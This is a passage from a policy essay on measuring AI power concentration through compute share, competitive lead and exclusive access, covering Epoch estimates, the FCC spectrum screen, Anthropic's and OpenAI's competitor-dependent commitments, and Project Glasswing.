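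The last choice is whether to count a company's whole stock of computing power or only the part it can devote to a single project. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, but roughly half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business, and some of the rest went to advertising and video recommendations. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users.

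Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power, which would help with this last choice. But these reports would show how a company uses its chips now. A chief executive planning to seize power could break contracts with customers and move the chips serving them to a secret project, so a company's total stock of chips is the safer measure of what it could do.

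### Owners and renters

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's in its ownership figures.

Suppose a cloud company owns 10 million of the world's 40 million chips and rents 4 million of them to a developer. Measured by ownership, the cloud company has 25% and the developer has nothing. Measured by use, the cloud company has 15% and the developer has 10%. If the rule covers chips that a company "owns or can use", the cloud company has 25%, the developer has 10%, and the 4 million rented chips count twice. If the rule covers only chips that a company both owns and uses for its own AI models, the rented chips count toward neither company's share, because the developer doesn't own them and the cloud company doesn't use them.

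Contracts can make it hard to assign chips to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips, and Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's computing power excludes them. Including them would add about 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. A count based on ownership would still assign those chips to SpaceX.

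The renter and the owner of chips have different kinds of control. The renter decides which models the chips run, and the owner can cut the renter off. A rule could require that owners' and users' shares be published separately and never added together.

Contracts for future capacity raise a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity that will come online over a number of years. Counting this capacity toward a trigger would give early warning, but it would also include chips that are not yet in operation.

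### What the estimates show

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

These figures are estimates, not entries in a public register. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from chip makers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys. Financial analysts have estimated the split, mostly for 2024, and Epoch checks their numbers against the companies' capital spending. For instance, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia was receiving a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom.

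Epoch then runs simulations that vary the uncertain inputs and publishes the median with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's own TPU chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. The estimates also go out of date quickly. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it triples again in 2026, the chips in these estimates will make up only a third of the stock by the end of the year.

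Shares look much smaller when chips are counted by who uses them. The table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last two columns show each median as a share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold and of 12 million, the lowest estimate of the number running.

| Developer | Median use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 20 million | Share of 12 million |
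|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody outside the two companies can be sure which was ahead.

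In Epoch's data, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together owned about 60% of global AI computing power, and Meta owned roughly 10%. These figures do not support Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. A shorter post from Epoch AI does give a share of about two-thirds, but for all five companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure, a different measure, in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

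Even if the claim about three companies were correct, the HHI might still be below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Three equal holders of exactly two-thirds would have 22.2% each and contribute about 1,480 (3 × 22.2²). If the owners of the remaining third are all tiny, they add almost nothing. A fourth owner with 18% would add 324 and push the index just over the threshold. An unequal split among the three could also exceed it. Shares of 40%, 20% and 6.7% also add up to two-thirds, but they contribute about 2,040.

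Epoch's own figures also imply a low index. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. The other four companies share 46%, which adds 529 points if their shares are equal and at most 1,066 if none is larger than Google's. The five together contribute about 1,150 to 1,700 points. If the index is calculated by country, the American companies' combined 71% alone contributes more than 5,000.

These shares could change quickly. Epoch gives a deliberately simple projection in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their stock each year while the world's total triples. Their joint share would pass one-third in less than two years, double to 40% in two and a half, and reach about 80% within five.

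According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. This growth may not last, because capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies cannot keep growing faster than the industry that supplies them.

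### A one-third line for radio spectrum

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already applies a share threshold to a scarce input, the radio spectrum that mobile phone companies need. Under its "spectrum screen", the FCC analyses a local market case by case if a deal would give a company more than about a third of the suitable spectrum there. *FCC Spells Out Spectrum Screen Policies* (Zeman, 2014) described the current policy when the agency adopted it. The FCC can still approve a deal that exceeds the threshold.

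The 2014 policy also added some spectrum bands to the total and removed others. According to the text published in the Federal Register, the FCC treats further concentration of spectrum below 1 gigahertz, which carries farther than higher frequencies, as an "enhanced factor" in its analysis. The FCC expresses the one-third line as a quantity of spectrum, which changes over time. In 2020 it was 250 megahertz, up from 240, according to a filing by AT&T (2020). The FCC also applies the screen to secondary-market transactions, in which companies acquire spectrum from one another instead of from the government.

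The FCC still uses the screen. In 2026, it found that a licence deal for Verizon stayed below the total screen but triggered the enhanced review in 98 local markets. It judged competitive harm unlikely and approved the deal. An exchange between T-Mobile and Grain triggered neither test, and the FCC approved it the same year. When AT&T acquired licences from Array in 2025, the FCC reviewed two of 221 markets more closely and approved the deal. It also waived a firm but temporary 40-megahertz limit on how much of one band a company could hold.

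A run of approvals could mean that the screen is too weak, or that companies design their deals to pass it. But the decisions show that a regulator can use a share limit for years as a reason to ask questions.

The FCC's spectrum screen would be difficult to copy for AI chips. The FCC knows the total amount of spectrum because it issues the licences, and it can review a company's share when it is asked to consent to a transfer. No agency licenses AI chips, and a company's share can rise without any deal if it installs new chips faster than its rivals. Lawmakers would have to create an occasion for review, for instance by requiring consent for cloud contracts above a certain size.

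### Whether a large share brings the best models

Among the leading developers, computing power seems only loosely related to capability. Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch thought Google DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI at coding tasks that models carry out on their own. Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented and was still spending heavily to catch up. China had about 5% of the world total, but Epoch described the models made by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers as not too far behind. Five developers with wide error margins are too few for a proper statistical test, but a regulator who ranked them by computing power would have put them in a different order than one who ranked them by capability.

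A single training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months. Those 16,000 chips are less than 0.1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

Training results that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that a run of this size can produce a leading model. Most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reported the results, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by "pretraining loss". This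 is a measure of how well a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions.

Later training also adds capability that pretraining results do not predict. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

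In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN writes that the 10^26 figure includes the later training and calls the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large stocks of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Other developers may also need more computing power for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their data. The article also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research.

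The final training run uses only part of a developer's computing power. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and a company with more chips can test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a developer with four times the research compute and equal labour would progress about 87% faster (4^0.45 ≈ 1.87). METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once growth in research compute is included.

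Barnett (2025) reached a less favourable result for governing AI through chips. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. He concluded that caps on computing power alone, even as tight as eight H100s, would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible because many useful ideas take little computing power to test, while the most demanding ones, whose requirements double every year, favour developers with the most chips. Compute share is therefore a better guide to who will probably find the next method than to who can use a method once it is public.

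### When a spending advantage lasts

Whether a large holder of computing power can stay ahead also depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose spending on computing grows exponentially with a follower whose budget is fixed. Better chips and algorithms still make the follower's effective computing power grow exponentially, but more slowly than the leader's. The paper calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on that measure eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

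Formally, P(C) is the performance that effective computing power C buys, and b and a are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the follower, with b > a > 1. From the same starting point C₀, the measure is meek if, for every such pair of growth factors,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. Given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is computing power. Very few measures of practical interest grow that slowly.

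The same models can produce both results. Suppose a developer needs 100 times the computing power to halve the chance that its model fails at one step of a task (the paper derives roughly 90 times). The leader's effective computing power grows 100-fold every two years and the follower's every four. Both begin with a 50% failure rate per step. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of log(0.5) / log(1 − ε) steps.

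| Year | Leader's success per step | Follower's success per step | Gap (percentage points) | Leader's task length (steps) | Follower's task length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 9.4 | 22 | 5 |
| 12 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 5.5 | 88 | 11 |
| 20 | 99.95% | 98.4% | 1.5 | 1,419 | 44 |

By year 20, a customer who checks every step would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a long project would find the leader's model 32 times as capable.

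These results come from different growth rates, but a compute share can stay constant while everyone's computing power grows. If the leader in this example always had four times the follower's computing power, its advantage in task length would settle at about 23%. A rising share is therefore more worrying than a large but stable one, at least for model quality.

Some dangerous capabilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement may matter little, such as the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach such thresholds eventually, so a large compute share would give only temporary control. Other dangers depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and whether the attacker can outwit an active defender. A ministry that defends itself with last year's model against an attacker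 with a newer one is vulnerable in the meantime, even if the gap will close in the long run.

The theory also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the follower catches up more slowly, though it still catches up on meek measures as long as some progress is shared. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when a developer uses its extra chips to run more copies of a model instead of a better one. In a seizure of power, the number of copies may matter as much as their quality, because a holder with ten times the chips of its nearest rival can put ten times as many AI workers on an attack even if both have the same model.

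## Lead over competitors

Compute share helps predict which developer will be ahead. A developer's lead is the time a competitor would need to match its best system, released or not. Davidson and his co-authors worry about leads of a few months during a period of fast progress, so a trigger based on lead would address their concern more directly than one based on sales or chips. Anthropic has already written a trigger based on lead for itself.

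### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it included an appendix of commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The appendix remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The commitments are voluntary, bind no other company and cover three scenarios.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, similar to what it recommends for the whole industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

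The "Competitors have strong safety measures" trigger applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay its own models until it does.

The weakest commitment is "general upleveling". If a competitor adopts a safety measure that works significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything.

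A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. In November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold, based partly on expected future models. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify those models or say when they will arrive. The first condition of the lead scenario also covers a model Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may already satisfy it, but outsiders cannot tell.

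The second condition is harder to meet, because to have "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model, Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are building in secret. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its best judgment. It also leaves "soon" and "significant lead" undefined. Anthropic's chief executive says that leading US companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so if "soon" includes the next few months, the scenario would rarely apply.

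The duty also begins and ends under different standards. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that the lead is significant, so the company is free to proceed in doubtful cases.

### A duty that ends with the lead

Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, halts development completely, and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If the safety work takes four months, Anthropic finishes it while still four months ahead. If the work takes ten months, the lead falls below two months after about six, and Anthropic may resume development with four months of safety work left. The commitment can therefore never delay the company by much more than its lead.

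Anthropic argues in the policy's introduction that the total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. On this view, a lead gives a company time to work on safety, and pausing after the lead is gone doesn't help.

This reasoning concerns catastrophic risk in a race between companies. Anthropic did not write the appendix to prevent power concentration, and the duty does not require a leader to give others access to its systems or explain how it uses them. A company with a long lead might harm its rivals. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three ways of developing AI safely that the industry had discussed. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*,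 a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which rivals train and run their models.

The lead scenario does bear on power inside the company, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which it does not normally commit to following unilaterally, include controls on its own chief executive. When it is clearly in the lead, it commits to making an argument "along the lines of" those recommendations. The controls therefore come closest to being obligatory when rivals are least able to check him, though Anthropic could still make the argument some other way.

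*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the February rewrite, anticipates that some readers will be upset that the company moved away from "hard commitments". It responds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair point about the earlier versions, but Anthropic can revise the appendix too. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

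Some critics object to companies trying to lead at all. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices push others to copy them. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can exert the same influence from second or joint-first place, and that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race as well. He also considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the months of caution that Anthropic promises when it leads may not make up for the time everyone lost because it raced to take the lead.

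In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, treats restraint on capabilities as one of three factors in developing AI safely, alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. The scenario of a lead over competitors is an attempt to make that restraint feasible for one company acting alone.

### OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival

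OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead commits the company to act when it is behind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for acting.

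OpenAI meant the pledge to prevent a late race in which nobody has time for safety, but it would also reduce the number of independent developers. If two of three leading companies followed the same rule and the third came close to AGI, one project would remain, with the staff and perhaps the chips of all three. A regulator worried about power concentration would want the projects to stay separate, even if the remaining one were very careful. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it does not explain how to reconcile the two promises.

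The condition is also difficult to check. Someone has to estimate a rival's chance of success within two years and decide whether it has the right values, and the company best placed to make both judgments has a commercial incentive to conclude that the rival falls short.

The pledge may no longer reflect OpenAI's policy. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and did not repeat the pledge. He wrote instead that OpenAI might need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, which contains the pledge, was still on the company's website in June.

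In the principles, Altman promises to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and earlier that month he wrote that the only solution was for no one to have the "ring of power". This explains why the company might prefer several strong developers to a single joint project, and having several developers also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also has a clause that depends on rivals. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause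 is easier to apply than the Charter pledge because a release is public, but it can only loosen OpenAI's duties.

Anthropic also allows itself to consider what others do. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

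### Turning a gap into months

None of these clauses contains a formula for a lead. The usual method starts from an index that combines many capability tests into one score, because a single test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. The lead in months is then

L = 12 × (S₁ − S₂) / r

where S₁ is the leader's score, S₂ is the follower's, and r is the number of points the follower gains in a year.

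Converting a gap in capability scores into a lead in months requires a rate of progress, which has to be estimated from past models. On the capability index that Anthropic uses, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 140, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic released them about eight months apart, in June 2024 and February 2025, so the gain was roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 6 points is a lead of about 4.8 months.

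Two models are a poor basis for a trend. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which scored 137, in February 2025 and o3, which scored 149, about seven weeks later. At that rate, about 90 points a year, the same 6-point gap would be a lead of less than a month. A regulator would need a rate fitted to many models over several years, and would have to choose the method before anyone knew which developers it would affect.

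The scores are uncertain as well. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A measured gap of 6 points then has a 90% interval of roughly 1.3 to 10.7 points, which at 15 points a year corresponds to a lead of about 1 to 8.5 months. These scores therefore could not establish whether the developer is above or below a six-month threshold.

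The answer depends even more on which models the regulator compares. In this invented example, developer A has a released model that scores 160 and an unreleased one that scores 168. Its closest rival, B, has a released model at 155 and an unreleased one at 165. The best open-weight model scores 148. The rate is again 15 points a year.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | A's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
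| A's released model and B's released model | 5 | 4.0 |
| A's unreleased model and B's released model | 13 | 10.4 |
| A's released model and B's unreleased model | −5 | −4.0 |
| A's unreleased model and B's unreleased model | 3 | 2.4 |
| A's unreleased model and the open-weight model | 20 | 16.0 |

A regulator with only public scores would put A's lead at four months, while inspectors with access to A alone would put it at more than ten. Judging whether B could check A requires comparing their unreleased models, which takes access to both companies. The open-weight comparison shows how far the general public and small defenders lag behind A.

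The formula also assumes the follower's past rate will continue. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. If the whole field doubled its pace to 30 points a year, a 6-point gap would shrink to 2.4 months. If only the leader speeds up, the follower falls further behind. For example, if a leader at 160 gains 30 points a year and a follower at 154 gains 15, the leader passed the follower's current score 2.4 months ago, but the follower needs 4.8 months to reach the leader's. A year later the scores are 190 and 169, and the follower needs almost 17 months to reach 190.

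A regulator who measures a company's lead by how long ago it was where its competitor is now will understate the lead if the company is pulling away. This method is tempting because it uses only known scores, while estimating how long the competitor will take to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast.

Companies have trouble noticing their own acceleration. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant speed-up until after it had happened. Forecasts for future models would help, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them. The company said its redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. A forward-looking measure of lead would need this kind of information from every leading company, and each has a reason to keep it from the others.

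Pretraining loss might give an earlier signal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss figures over time, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use them to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from later training, so two companies with equal loss could be many months apart.

An overall index can also hide the lead that matters most. Two developers might have the same score while one is far better at finding weaknesses in software. To judge the danger to a defence ministry, a regulator would have to compare hacking ability directly, using fewer tests and so getting noisier results.

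### How long leads have lasted

Release dates show roughly how long leads have lasted. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals took about a year to release models that matched it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and coding, and published its weights for anyone to download.

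These dates show when models became public, which is later than when their developers first had them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Its lead was about nineteen months if measured from then until rivals released comparable models, but the rivals also had their models for some time before release. The true lead can't be known without the date each company finished training.

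The best evidence for late 2026 is an estimate by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also put the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei knows the field well, but he gave the first estimate to show how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its next model for six weeks, and a closer race makes that sacrifice look larger.

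If he is roughly right, a trigger set at a six-month lead would seldom have caught a US company measured against its US rivals. The same trigger measured against Chinese developers might have caught several US companies at once, so it would reflect the country's lead more than any one holder's. A three-month trigger would catch more, but the measurement error in the example above is larger than three months in each direction.

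The short record of close races does not show that leads will stay short, because people did most of the research during that period. The danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe begins when one company's AI systems speed up its progress and its rivals' systems do not do the same for them, and there is no past example of that.

### How companies might respond to a lead trigger

A duty that applies once a company's lead reaches a certain size gives the company a reason to understate that lead. The company can run the most revealing tests late, report results from a weaker configuration or keep its best model away from evaluators. Customers and investors give it a reason to exaggerate its lead instead. Anthropic, for example, began trading on the stock market in November 2026, and a company that sells shares wants buyers to believe it is ahead. The law punishes misleading statements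 in a prospectus, so a regulator could compare what a company tells investors with what it says about its rivals when a duty is at stake.

A company can also admit its own results but claim that a rival is close behind. The claim is hard to refute because the rival's unreleased work is secret, and the rival may be happy to let customers believe it. Under Anthropic's appendix, a sincere mistake would have the same effect as a lie, because the duty depends on what the company believes. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of the policy. An outside reviewer also checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but would not test whether its beliefs about rivals were correct.

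If a leader must slow down while no competitor is close, a follower gains by hiding how close it is. It can catch up in secret while the leader waits, then release a model when it is ready. A trigger based only on public scores would reward this secrecy, and the leader would have good grounds to complain.

Some companies might slow down to stay under the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a six-month lead, and a developer that is five and a half months ahead discovers a training method that would add two more. It could leave the method unused until its rivals have advanced. This is a good outcome for a regulator who wants rivals to stay close enough to act as a check on the leader, but only while the method stays unused, and the company could start using it at any time. The public would also wait longer for the benefits of better models. Alternatively, the developer could stay under the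 threshold by licensing its model to a competitor. A second company would then have the model, but there would also be a second place from which someone could steal the weights.

These incentives get worse as the consequence of crossing the threshold gets more severe. Few companies would fake test results to avoid a questionnaire, but many would be tempted to if they had to stop work for months.

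### Pacing laws and the size of the lead

Amodei's November essay approaches the problem through the speed of the whole industry. He had already called for slower progress in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. The second essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles as follows:

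- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
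- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

The law's scope comes closest to a measure of lead, because "near the frontier" describes a company's position relative to others. But a company a year ahead would have the same duties as one a month behind.

The waiting period would still affect leads. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in law, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new model that advances the frontier to do research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. For a company with a three-month lead, 14 days is about 15% of that lead, and 60 to 90 days is two-thirds to all of it. The company would lose less than that because its researchers could keep working with older models, and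 its lead would shrink only if it waited alone. Under a law, US rivals would wait too and the gap would change little, so no official would have to measure it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that would narrow leads as a side effect. According to Kaplan, each company would commit not to cross a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. The leading company would reach the limit first. If it were four months ahead and needed three months to reach the milestone, its lead would shrink to one month, provided its rival's own safety work was ready by the time the rival reached the limit. Otherwise, the leader could pull away again while still complying with the limit.

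Amodei's proposals would not slow developers in China. He combines them with tighter export controls on chips, partly to keep the lead that makes caution possible. Mowshowitz criticizes other parts of Amodei's essay but agrees that the US advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the US lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slower development he believes it would take to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing" while also trying to slow China down. That fallback resembles Anthropic's release clause applied to a whole country, and it would require the US government to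 keep estimating how close Chinese developers were, including with their unreleased models.

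## Exclusive access to the most capable systems

Exclusive access means that only one holder, or a few, can use a capability that others lack. A developer's lead over its competitors does not determine who can use its best system. One company might sell its newest model to anyone with a credit card, while another with the same lead keeps its model for a dozen directors. Davidson and his co-authors treat exclusive access as a risk factor for coups in its own right. It can also change much faster than a lead, because a company only has to open or close accounts.

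### Four things to measure

A regulator could measure four aspects of exclusivity separately: how many independent organisations can use the capability, how long the holder has had it alone, how much more capable the holder's version is than what others can use, and how many people in the holder's organisation can use it without restrictions. The table gives a trigger for each. The thresholds are illustrative, and no law or company uses them.

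| Part | What a regulator would measure | Illustrative trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outside users | Organisations that can use the capability and that the holder neither owns nor controls | Fewer than 5 |
| Exclusivity period | Days from the holder's first use until independent parties can use a comparable capability | More than 60 |
| Gap between versions | Difference in success rate on a fixed set of tasks between the holder's version and the best one open to the public | More than 20 percentage points |
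| Unrestricted insiders | People inside the holder who can use a version without safeguards | Fewer than 20 |

The number of outside users depends on which organisations count as independent. A subsidiary clearly does not, but a customer that uses the model through the holder's servers is harder to classify, because the holder can read its requests and close its account. A strict count would include only organisations that could keep using the capability against the holder's wishes. For most leading models, that count would be zero or close to it, since developers rarely hand over the weights.

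The exclusivity period starts with the holder's first use, so a company cannot postpone it by delaying a release. When it ends depends on the meaning of "comparable", which could be defined by the gap between versions. For example, the period might end once the gap falls below 20 points.

That gap grows with the length of the task. Suppose the holder's version succeeds at 95% of the steps in a computer intrusion and the public version at 85%. That 10-point difference is well under the illustrative line. But an intrusion that needs ten successful steps in a row would work about 60% of the time with the holder's version (0.95¹⁰) and about 20% with the public one (0.85¹⁰), a gap of 40 points. A rule would have to specify the task length as well as the threshold.

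The number of insiders is the most awkward of the four. Security specialists want few people to have access to an unrestricted model, because any of them could steal or misuse it, but people who fear a coup worry when the number is low. A company might also hand out accounts just to stay above 20. The number matters less if each use needs a second person's approval, or if staff who do not answer to the chief executive can read the logs. A low count is therefore a better reason to ask who supervises the insiders than to require the company to add more.

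### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

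Anthropic's employees had access to the model first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, reports that the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. It then opened an early version to staff on February 24. A footnote states that the decision to withhold the model from the public did not come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. No other trigger required the decision either, so it was at Anthropic's discretion.

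Through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Eleven outside launch partners joined: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed members to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

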